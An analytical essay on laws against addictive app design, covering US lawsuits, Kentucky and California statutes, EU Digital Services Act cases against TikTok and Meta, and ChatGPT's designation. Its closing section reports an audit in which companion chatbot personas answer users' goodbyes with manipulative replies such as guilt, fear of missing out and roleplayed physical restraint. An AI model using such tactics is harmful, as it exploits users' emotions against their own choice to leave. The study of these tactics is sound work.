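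Several states have sued Snap over Snapchat features they call addictive, mostly under general consumer law. The Florida Attorney General (2025) sued under both the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices and H.B. 3, which bars 13-year-olds from such platforms and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection followed in June 2025 with its *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025). The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* (2026) relies on a deceptive practices law and a statute on protecting children online.

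These cases concern far more than streaks. According to KSL's *Utah sues Snapchat for 'deceptive,' addictive features, saying the app harms children*, Utah wants to stop "deceptive design features that addict children" and also blames Snapchat's design for drug sales and sexual exploitation. A state could win such a case without proving anything about streak counters.

A Snapstreak is hard to challenge as deceptive because users can plainly see it. A deception claim works better against what a company tells parents, and Florida does accuse Snap of deceiving them about the app's risks. Under that theory, a streak is one more risk to disclose, and Snap could keep it by adding a candid warning. A warning would not answer a claim of unfairness, but to show injury, a state would have to separate the harm done by streaks from the harm done by everything else on a teenager's phone.

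Snap answered Texas's lawsuit in general terms, citing its safeguards, safety tutorials and work with experts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*. After a judge temporarily blocked Utah's age-verification law for social media, Snap told the Daily Herald that the state was using its lawsuit to impose the same requirements.

On 23 February 2026, Nevada's Supreme Court denied a petition by Snap in the state's case against the company. The Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory* (2026) presents the denial as clearing the way for a trial in state court. The court did not decide whether Snapchat's design had harmed anyone.

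### Kentucky's definition

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by naming the feature. The Kentucky General Assembly's House Bill 227, *An Act relating to addictive online platforms* (2026), does this in the version introduced in January 2026. Its list of "addictive features" includes awards, badges, tiers and any other recognition based on hours spent, followers, number of posts, "frequency or regularity of postings, or any other metric of usage". A displayed streak easily fits that description. A separate item on push notifications about events in a user's account would probably cover the late-night warning.

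The bill would bar large platforms from showing these features to children, even with a parent's consent. As with the gambling test for loot boxes, the state would not have to prove intent, concealment or injury. This makes the rule simpler, but it also means that a badge for regular posting is treated like an endless feed, whether or not a child finds the badge helpful.

The bill defines a child as someone under 13, but after 25 hours of use within six months, a platform would have to estimate a user's age and treat them as a child unless it was 80% confident that they were over 16. Most 15-year-olds would therefore lose their streaks, as would some adults whose age the platform could not establish.

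The ban also covers companion apps with more than ten million registered users. But the clause on awards refers only to use of "the social media platform", which the bill defines as a service whose content comes mainly from its account holders. Much of what a Replika user reads comes from a model. Read literally, the clause would not cover Replika's daily coins and relationship levels, even though the ban applies to the app. A court might still count them as addictive features, since the bill's list of such features is not presented as complete, but it would be safer for the drafters to name companion platforms in the clause.

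## TikTok under the European Union's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online services to assess how their own design might harm people and then reduce the risk, whereas Kentucky's bill lists the features it would ban. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this duty. In 2024 it opened investigations into the ordinary feed of the short-video app TikTok and into a TikTok rewards programme. The rewards case ended first, and the Commission announced preliminary findings on the feed in 2026.

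### Points for watching

TikTok Lite, a slimmer version of the app, ran a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission suspected TikTok of launching the programme without a "prior diligent assessment of the risks it entails", in particular its addictive effect, according to a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, *TikTok’s “addictive design” provisionally found to be a breach of the DSA* (2026). Article 34 of the Act requires a very large service to assess its risks before adding any function likely to have a critical impact on them (reproduced by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights in *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022). TikTok committed to withdrawing the programme from the EU permanently, and the Commission made that commitment legally binding.

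The points were neither hidden nor a gamble, so a test for deception or gambling would probably have missed them. The Commission could open a case because TikTok had apparently launched the programme before assessing its risks. The case ended with a commitment from TikTok rather than a finding of breach, and the Commission never established whether the points made people watch more than they wanted to.

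### Articles 25, 28, 34 and 35

| Article | Whom it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms, except those run by small companies | No interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs free and informed decisions |
| 28 | The same platforms, if minors can use them | Appropriate and proportionate measures for minors' privacy, safety and security |
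| 34 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | An assessment of systemic risks every year, and before critical new functions |
| 35 | The same very large services | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |

Article 25 comes closest to a ban on manipulation, and it does not mention intent. But its second paragraph, quoted in Prighter's *Online interface design and organisation* (2025), excludes any practice already covered by the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection regulation. Those laws are broad. A cancellation process that wears subscribers down is a commercial practice, and a consent banner that hides the "reject" button falls under data protection law. A platform could argue that keeping people scrolling past advertisements is also a commercial practice. If that argument succeeded, the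 design could still be unlawful, but an authority would have to pursue it under consumer law, which applies a different test.

The Commission did rely on Article 25 in its 2025 decision against X, the social network, whose blue check marks it considered misleading. X objected that the finding interfered with its freedom to conduct a business. The Commission answered that the law may limit that freedom where necessary and proportionate, as Isola (2026) recounts in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*. Because the check mark case concerned deception, the decision offers little guidance on a feed that holds people's attention without misleading them.

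Article 28 protects minors but doesn't specify which features a platform must change. According to its text in EdLaw's *Online-platform gate and protection of minors*, platforms need not process extra personal data to find out who is a minor, whereas Kentucky's bill would make them estimate ages. In guidelines under this article, the Commission says platforms should not expose minors to persuasive design that can lead to addictive behaviour. Slaughter and May says the guidelines do not define such design.

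Articles 34 and 35 regulate how a company studies and manages the risks of its own product. Under Article 34, the company's risk assessment must cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on public health and minors, as well as serious consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being, according to the text published by Prighter. Because foreseeable effects count, the Commission need not wait for the harm to happen. The article does not mention addiction, but one of the Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, refers to interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions".

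Pałka and Ilczuk (2026) argue in *Social media and mental harms under the Digital Services Act* that Article 34 protects individual mental well-being, public mental health and the fundamental right to mental integrity. Individual well-being matters most here, because a person's well-being can decline long before a psychiatrist would diagnose anything, and social media addiction is not an officially recognised disorder.

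If Articles 34 and 35 applied to Nightjar, the Commission could ask whether the company had studied how Otis's pleas affect people who have said they are going to bed, and what it had done about the results. It would not have to establish why Ruth stayed until 10:10. If the company had never studied the pleas, that alone could be a breach, even if no user had been manipulated. The rule is also weaker than a ban, since a company that studied the pleas properly and dealt with the harmful ones could keep the rest.

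Slaughter and May object that this relies on "self-incrimination", because companies that profit from engagement must explain how their products are bad for users. That is true, but drug companies also have to report side effects, and nobody else has such good access to the data. The greater problem is that the company chooses which data to look at, and the case against TikTok's feed began with that choice.

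### The findings of February 2026

Infinite scroll loads more videos before the user reaches the end of the feed, and autoplay starts a video without a tap. Both remove points at which the user would otherwise have to decide whether to continue. The recommender system gives the user a reason to continue by choosing videos they will probably like. Some are better than others, so a really good one arrives after an unpredictable number of swipes, much as a pigeon on a variable-ratio schedule gets grain after an unpredictable number of pecks.

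On 6 February 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Act. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". It says the constant supply of new content can put users' brains into "autopilot mode", and that research shows this may lead to compulsive behaviour.

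The complaint about risk assessment is that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. Both are reasonable to check. For example, a 14-year-old watching videos at one in the morning on a school night may well have stayed up later than she meant to, although TikTok would have to ask her to confirm it.

On mitigation, the Commission considered TikTok's screen-time tools easy to dismiss and said that its parental controls demand time and skill from parents. According to Isola, TikTok sets a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors and makes it optional for adults. The criticism makes sense because a limit that users can easily dismiss relies on their self-control, which the Commission believes the feed has already weakened. However, the announcement gives no figures for how often people dismiss the prompts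 or how much longer they stay.

The Commission said that TikTok needed to change "the basic design of its service". It suggested:

- disabling infinite scroll "over time", which could mean phasing it out or switching it off after a period of use;
- adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night;
- adapting the recommender system.

Isola's comparison shows that TikTok's 2023 assessment listed ten systemic risks, none of them about excessive use. According to Barhebréus's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*, the Commission opened formal proceedings on 19 February 2024. TikTok's report for that year added a category covering online well-being. In 2025 the company reworded this as a risk "related to online engagement", but its measures hardly changed. Meta's reports on Facebook and Instagram had no separate category for mental well-being. TikTok, the first company to face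 findings on addictive design, had therefore written more about the problem than Meta, its main rival. If that became a pattern, companies would learn to write less about such risks in their reports.

### TikTok's reply and the dispute over evidence

TikTok called the findings "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok did not address the evidence in that statement, but lawyers outside the company have raised more detailed objections.

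Slaughter and May argue that companies cannot know when high engagement becomes illegal addiction, because the Act neither defines nor expressly prohibits addictive design. They note that the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found no specific EU provisions on the subject and said this left "legal uncertainty". That is awkward for the Commission, but a general duty can cover a danger that no specific rule mentions. After two years of proceedings, TikTok had good reason to expect regulators to be concerned about compulsive use, but much less reason to expect them to find fault with infinite scroll itself, which many apps use.

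Another objection is that the Commission may have shown only that these features are correlated with harm. Pałka and Ilczuk accept that much of the research is correlational and that people who are already depressed may turn to social media to cope, though they also cite experiments in which people who cut down on it felt better. A correlation and a plausible mechanism are enough reason to study a risk, as Article 34 requires. But forcing a company to rebuild its product under Article 35 should require evidence that the new design would reduce the harm and that a milder change would not.

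The figures the Commission has quoted in public do not provide that evidence. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that TikTok is "by far" the platform that 13- to 18-year-olds in the EU use most after midnight, and that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*). The first figure may partly reflect TikTok's popularity at every hour. The second is alarming, but it doesn't show what infinite scroll contributes. Heavy use alone also doesn't establish addiction. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) notes that doctors diagnose alcohol addiction by the harm it causes, not by the amount a person drinks.

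The Commission says it also examined TikTok's internal data, reviewed the scientific literature and interviewed experts, so its full case may be stronger. An experiment would help more than another literature review. TikTok could switch off infinite scroll after 45 minutes for a random half of its users, leave it on for the rest, and compare how much each group watched after midnight and how many people said they had stayed longer than they intended. TikTok would struggle to defend keeping the feature if the groups differed a lot, but the Commission would have a poor case for removing it if they barely differed.

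Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, told Daher that the Commission was in effect asking TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. Slaughter and May add that forcing TikTok to redesign its app could benefit rivals that keep the same features. The Commission's next case largely addressed this concern about rivals.

### Meta, rabbit holes and the wait for a decision

In July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, even though Meta had not listed addictive design as a separate risk. The Commission wants Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll and could fine the company up to $12 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.

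Later that month the Commission also provisionally found that TikTok did too little to protect minors. MediaPost's *TikTok Safety Policies For Minors Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) mentions cyberbullying and predatory behaviour among the risks, so this case is less about engagement than the February case.

A third set of findings against TikTok, about "rabbit holes" in its personalised For You feed, followed on 6 November. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the system recommends. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* warns that this can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the alleged breaches are again of Articles 34 and 35.

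The February remedies would not necessarily solve this problem. A feed that stopped every 45 minutes could still fill those minutes with videos about despair. A system that recommends more of whatever holds a user's attention can produce this result after she lingers on sad videos for a few evenings, even if nobody at TikTok intended it. A prohibition on manipulation would be hard to apply to such a case if it required intent, but a duty to assess foreseeable effects clearly covers it.

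All of these findings were still preliminary in mid-November 2026. The Commission had not issued a final decision or a fine over addictive design at TikTok or Meta, or accepted commitments that would end either case. The decision against X came 17 months after the preliminary findings in that case. At the same pace, the Commission would reach a decision on TikTok's addictive design in about July 2027. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Stokel-Walker cites a report that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, hoped for revenue of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

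In February 2026 the Commission took up app rewards again, opening proceedings against Shein, an online fashion retailer, partly over rewards for activity in its app. Unlike the TikTok Lite case, this one might produce a ruling on whether such rewards are a systemic risk, if Shein does not withdraw them first.

Critics on both sides want clearer law. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the EU needs binding design rules rather than quick fixes, based on Amnesty International's research on children and depressive content. The law firm Slaughter and May would have preferred the Commission to wait for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned law meant to address addictive design directly. The firm has a point about predictability, but waiting would have left existing feeds alone for years while the EU negotiated the text and gave companies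 time to comply.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot to be designated under the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). The Commission gave OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the duties on systemic risk, including risks to minors and to mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). These duties, in Articles 34 and 35, do not depend on a list of features, so they can apply to a reply a model generates as readily as to a video feed.

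It is less clear which of ChatGPT's replies the rules cover. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 34 extends to a service's "related systems", and suggest that the chat function may be one of them. But a recital in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) can be cited for the opposite view, because it states that when only some of a company's services fall under the Act, the rules apply only to those services.

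The argument for including the model is fairly strong when the same model writes both search answers and ordinary replies. It is weaker for a user who confides in ChatGPT every evening and never searches for anything, although that is the use most like Ruth's.

Articles 25 and 28 are even harder to apply, because they cover online platforms but not search engines. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from its users and disseminates it to the public at their request. An app where people publish characters for strangers to chat with might qualify. Nightjar would not qualify, because Ruth's conversations are private and the company's own model writes Otis's lines. Nightjar is not a search engine either, so none of the four articles would apply to it, however many users it had.

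## American trials, the Meta settlement and California's ban on addictive features

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Digital Services Act, so the main challenges to social media feeds have come from lawsuits by users and state governments. Many of the users' suits treat a feed like a dangerous product. Someone hurt by a badly designed ladder can sue its maker for negligence by showing that the company did not take reasonable care and that this was a substantial cause of the injury. She can also sue for failure to warn if the company knew, or should have known, about a danger that users would not notice. Neither claim requires her to prove that the maker meant harm or that a law prohibited that kind of ladder.

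### Design, content and two defences

Suing over design also helps plaintiffs get around Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally stops courts from holding a website liable as the publisher of what its users post. If a girl develops an eating disorder after watching hundreds of dieting videos, a suit over the videos will probably fail, but one over the autoplay that started each video has a better chance because autoplay works the same way whatever the videos show.

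The line is harder to draw for a recommender system, because its function is to choose which posts people see. In 2023 two judges in California drew it in different places. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits, held that Section 230 barred claims that endless feeds and recommendation algorithms were defective, but allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state lawsuits, allowed negligence claims over addictive design because the features allegedly did harm regardless of what users watched. But she rejected strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable without having been careless, because she did not consider the platforms to be products.

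A failure-to-warn claim avoids much of this dispute because a company can put a warning on its sign-up page without removing or rearranging posts.

The other main defence is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Platforms argue that selecting and arranging posts is their own speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a trade-off between the two defences, in which a platform that adds its own material should lose some protection under Section 230 and gain some under the First Amendment. Nightjar would be an extreme case, because the company could hardly describe Otis's pleas as another user's posts but could try to defend them as speech.

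### The K.G.M. verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. She said that using social media as a child had addicted her to it and worsened her mental health problems. The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, according to Fortune (2026).

The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube shows what they had to decide. Two questions dealt with negligence: whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", and whether that was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Five more dealt with the failure to warn:

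1. Did YouTube know, or should it have known, that its design or operation was likely to be dangerous to a minor using it in a foreseeable way?
2. Did it know, or should it have known, that users would not realise the danger?
3. Did it fail to warn them adequately?
4. Would a reasonable company have given a warning or instructions?
5. Was the failure a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

Good Morning America reported that the jury answered yes to every question about both companies, by ten votes to two each time. California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

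The form does not mention infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications or any other feature. A jury can answer the first question by considering the whole product, so a designer at another company cannot tell from the verdict which feature to remove. The second question, about warnings, involves a kind of covertness, but it concerns hidden danger rather than hidden influence. A teenager may know that an app is designed to keep her using it without knowing what months of use could do to her.

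"Substantial factor" is also a fairly lenient test of causation. In California it means a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. It need not be the only cause, so a plaintiff can win even if she had other troubles.

Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, bringing Meta's total to $4.2 million and YouTube's to $1.8 million. Meta takes in $4.2 million in revenue about every eleven minutes. The verdict matters more for its possible influence on thousands of similar lawsuits, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*.

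Google said it would appeal, and Meta said it was considering its options, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Google's spokesman said YouTube is "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". This is a weak answer to a claim about design, because autoplay and recommendations work much the same way on both kinds of platform.

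A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The state accused Meta of breaking state consumer protection law, knowingly harming children's mental health and concealing what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. In such a case, a state does not have to show that a particular app caused a particular child's illness. But because the accusations ranged so widely, the verdict is even less informative than K.G.M.'s about features that prolong use.

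### Internal documents and the dispute over causation

Internal documents are valuable to plaintiffs because they can show what a company knew. GovBuddy's *AB 1709* (2026) reproduces a California law on addictive features, which opens with the legislature's findings about such documents across the industry. The legislature found that companies treated increasing "time spent" by young users as a central business objective, and that their staff compared the products to slot machines. One company's research described minors as "particularly sensitive to reinforcement in the form of social reward". Such evidence can establish that a company foresaw a danger, but not that the danger caused a particular person's depression.

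Researchers disagree about whether social media use lowers well-being, even across whole populations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in April, reviews the dispute. It cites an estimate by the psychologist Amy Orben that the correlation between social media use and lower well-being is between 0.10 and 0.15. Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation in well-being that use accounts for, about 1% to 2%. The committee points out that the correlation between lead exposure and children's IQ is only 0.11, and that this was enough to justify a public health campaign. The comparison shows that small correlations can matter, but the evidence of causation is stronger for lead. Scientists know how lead damages the brain, whereas the correlation for social media may arise partly because unhappy people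 use it more.

The committee cites conflicting views on causation. The psychologist Candice Odgers considers the data correlational at most, while a research programme at Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital says that rigorous experiments and long-term studies "strongly suggest" harm. The committee also cites a list from a review led by Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Anxious Generation* helped inspire the campaign for age limits. Of the 24 experiments and natural experiments listed, 19 found significant evidence of harm. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it gives a small, poor study as much weight as a large, careful one.

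The association between social media use and depressive symptoms is clearest among heavy users. In a British study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds, girls who used social media for three to five hours a day had 26% more depressive symptoms than those who used it for less than three, and girls who used it for over five hours had 50% more. The figures for boys were 21% and 35%. This does not prove causation, but a regulator considering limits would have some reason to start with time spent on social media.

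### Meta's settlement with the states

Attorneys general from across the country sued Meta in 2023 over compulsive use by children and teenagers, misleading statements about safety, and its collection of data from children under 13. Meta tried to stop the case with an appeal based on Section 230. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the appeal in August 2026, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The trial began before Judge Gonzalez Rogers on 18 August, and the parties settled eight days later.

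The widely reported $18 billion combines two agreements. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, plus more than $1 billion for Texas. But Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) explains that Meta has to pay only $12.19 billion of the $17.1 billion, over ten years, unless other platforms accept similar safety terms and payments. Some of the safety terms also depend on what those platforms do.

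| Terms of the main agreement | Meta alone | If other platforms agree to similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit for users under 18, Facebook and Instagram combined | Two hours | One hour |
| Overnight block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Payment over ten years | $12.19 billion | Up to $17.1 billion |

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the overnight block. This addresses one of the European Commission's complaints about TikTok, that its screen-time prompts were too easy to dismiss. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Meta must also block notifications to under-18s by default overnight and during school hours, remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer teenagers a feed that is not personalised. An independent auditor will check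 its compliance. The office also describes a "ban" on showing teenagers the number of likes, but PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) says that the agreement hides the counts by default. Meta has six months to make the changes, until around the end of February 2027.

Infinite scroll and autoplay do not appear on the Attorney General's list, and the personalised feed remains unless a teenager chooses the alternative. For most users under 18, then, the settlement limits time on the feed but does not change the way it keeps them using it. This is sensible, since the evidence mostly concerns hours of use. It was probably also easier to agree on, because the states did not have to show which feature caused the harm.

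The limits apply only to Meta's apps. American teenagers averaged 4.8 hours of social media a day in 2024, according to the Assembly committee, and someone who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta (2026) called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, saying the protections would be truly effective only if they did. If they did so and also agreed to similar payments, Meta would owe another $4.9 billion, but its young users would have fewer apps without these limits to switch to.

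The Daily Journal reported that Gonzalez Rogers worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise their accounts. She received the agreement at six in the morning but still signed it that day, saying she would not prolong complicated litigation "for a tweak".

New Mexico and Florida did not join the settlement. Florida's attorney general called the sum "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The article reports that Meta's revenue for 2025 was $201 billion. The guaranteed payments to the 47 states average $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of that revenue. They are far larger than K.G.M.'s award, but Meta could pay them every year without changing its business, so the limits on use may well matter more than the money.

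### Whether a personalised feed is speech

In 2024 California passed SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The law defines this, roughly, as a feed that selects or ranks users' posts based on information about the person viewing them. Meta, Google and TikTok sued, arguing that such feeds are protected speech. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the rule in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (5 August 2026).

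Davila first asked whether the feeds expressed anything. Each company said its feed carried a message. YouTube's, for example, was that the user would probably find the videos "interesting and enriching". Davila answered that the companies' algorithms used each user's history to predict what would keep that user engaged, and that the companies were not themselves deciding what was interesting. Davila called the result "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

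The companies also argued that people had shaped the feeds, for instance by choosing to make the algorithms maximise engagement. Davila was not persuaded. On his reasoning, engagement optimisation weakens a platform's free-speech defence, because a feed that ranks posts only by predicted viewing conveys less of a message than one that follows its editors' opinions.

TikTok had compared the rule to telling a newspaper which articles to print, as Courthouse News Service reported. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, calls the decision a blow both to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The newspaper comparison has some force, because an editor who prints whatever sells is still exercising judgement, and "give people what they want" is arguably an editorial policy. Davila's best reply is that an editor knows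 what the articles say, whereas these systems rank posts without understanding them. But that reply gets weaker as companies use AI models that analyse what a video shows.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some curated feeds as protected expression, but it has not settled how far this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Meta, Google and TikTok have appealed, and later in August Davila refused to suspend the rule during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

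Courts have blocked other parts of SB 976. In 2024 Davila blocked its default limits on notifications to minors at certain hours, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit blocked a default that hid like counts. Meta accepted versions of both in its settlement. A state can therefore use a settlement to obtain restrictions it may not be able to impose by statute, but the settlement binds only the company that signs it.

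### AB 1709 and the meaning of "addictive feature"

California's governor signed AB 1709 on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It is stricter than SB 976 for younger teenagers, although the legislature softened it considerably before passing it.

| | SB 976 (2024) | AB 1709, April 2026 draft | AB 1709 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Under 18 | Under 16 | Under 16 |
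| What platforms may not provide | Addictive feeds | An account of any kind | Addictive feeds, autoplay and any feature the Attorney General adds |
| Whether a parent can consent | Yes | No | No |

A 15-year-old may therefore keep an account if the platform removes every addictive feature from it, but otherwise the platform must delete the account. Penalties are up to $25,000 per affected minor for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one. A company that negligently left autoplay on for 10,000 fifteen-year-olds could owe $250 million. Only the Attorney General and local public prosecutors can sue.

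The enacted law defines an addictive feature as any of several "psychologically exploitative features" that are meant to maximise engagement and can foreseeably cause compulsive use. The list consists of an addictive feed, autoplay and anything else that the Attorney General defines as an addictive feature by regulation. The definition of an addictive feed closely follows the one in SB 976. The April draft gave more examples, including notifications, endless scrolling and any feature that learns from users' behaviour to prolong their use. *California's new teen social media law challenged in court* (Lecher, 2026) includes infinite scroll in the definition, but the enacted text mentions it only in the findings, so a platform could apparently still offer a 15-year-old infinite scroll through posts in chronological order.

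It is unclear whether the words about intent and compulsive use are elements that the state must prove in each case or only a description of feeds and autoplay as the legislature sees them. If they are a description, they would mainly limit what the Attorney General can add to the list. Suppose a website for schools plays the next chemistry lesson automatically. If the words are elements, the site can defend itself by showing that it chose autoplay to save pupils from searching for the next lesson. If they are only a description, the site must switch autoplay off for its younger pupils.

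The first reading gives the words more effect and fits the grammar slightly better. It would also make the law quite different from Kentucky's bill, which bans a list of features regardless of the designer's motives. California's wording could allow a harmless feature, but only after an argument about what the company intended and could have foreseen.

The state should find intent easier to prove than foreseeability. A/B tests that a company judges by time spent are good evidence of intent, and in the SB 976 case the platforms cited their decision to maximise engagement as proof of human judgement. Foreseeability is harder because the law does not define compulsive use, and high average use does not establish it. But the state would only have to show that losing control was a foreseeable result of the feature, not that any particular child had lost control.

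AB 1709 would do little about Nightjar, even if Ruth were fifteen. To count as addictive under the law, a feed must consist of media that users generate or share, but a model generates Otis's lines. The law's list of addictive features also doesn't include her streak or her gifts. The Attorney General could try to add such features by regulation, but California chose to deal with companion chatbots mainly through a separate law, which the governor signed the same day.

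### The objections and the new lawsuits

While the bill was in the state senate, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that the bill's definition covered "virtually every functional recommendation algorithm". It argued that using even basic information, such as whom a user follows or which posts they like, would make a feed addictive, so the bill remained in practice a ban on social media for under-16s. It also warned that age checks would push platforms to collect identity documents or face scans from everyone.

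EFF is right that the law covers feeds that use likes to rank posts, as most large platforms do. But it overstates how far the law restricts feeds based on follows. The law exempts posts by authors the user has expressly asked to see, provided that the platform uses no other personal information to rank them and does not play videos automatically. An ordinary chronological feed of friends' posts should qualify. Whether such a feed counts as access to social media is partly a matter of taste, but Instagram used to work roughly this way.

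Josh Lowenthal, the bill's author, replied to the free-speech objection that the bill "is not about speech or content, it is about harmful product design". Its sponsors, including the advocacy group Common Sense Media, argued that the evidence of harm is compelling and that companies cannot be trusted to reduce it themselves. These are reasons to act on feeds, but they do not explain why the definition should treat a feed built around the hobbies a teenager has listed the same as one that learns from every pause in her scrolling. EFF has the better argument on that narrower point.

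Meta, Google and TikTok challenged the law in three federal lawsuits on 4 November 2026, asking the courts to block it before January. Meta argues in its complaint that the law would make the state "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech", according to Lecher. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* that the suits mostly repeat arguments that Davila rejected in August. EPIC filed a brief supporting California in that case, but the arguments do overlap, since both laws use nearly the same definition of a feed.

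Davila's ruling does not settle the new cases, because the companies filed them in more than one federal court, other trial judges need not follow him, and he ruled on feeds rather than autoplay. AB 1709 also gives the companies an argument they lacked against SB 976, because a parent can no longer consent to a personalised feed for a 15-year-old.

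## Companion personas: farewell messages and audits of apps

A video feed keeps people watching partly by removing stopping points. A chat with a companion persona still has one, because users often say goodbye, but the app can use the persona's reply to keep them chatting. Otis's reply to Ruth, "You're leaving already?", is an example of the most common tactic De Freitas and colleagues found when they tested real apps.

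To measure how often people say they are leaving, they first searched three sets of real conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day, and 11.8% of those conversations included one. Only the Cleverbot result matches the researchers' closing discussion, which gives a figure of nearly a quarter for all three sets.

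Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, with rates above 50% in some of the longest. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that more involved users are more likely to say goodbye. Their method may explain part of the pattern, because they searched whole conversations and longer ones have more places for a match. Still, a company could detect many departures with just a list of phrases, and a goodbye is a much clearer sign of what a user wants than a pause in scrolling.

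### The audit of six apps

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, play the user so that they could collect many replies. After four exchanges of small talk, they sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, starting a new account or conversation each time. Two people then read every reply and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

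| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21.1% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The persona grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
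| Ignoring the goodbye | The persona carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have counted under two tactics.

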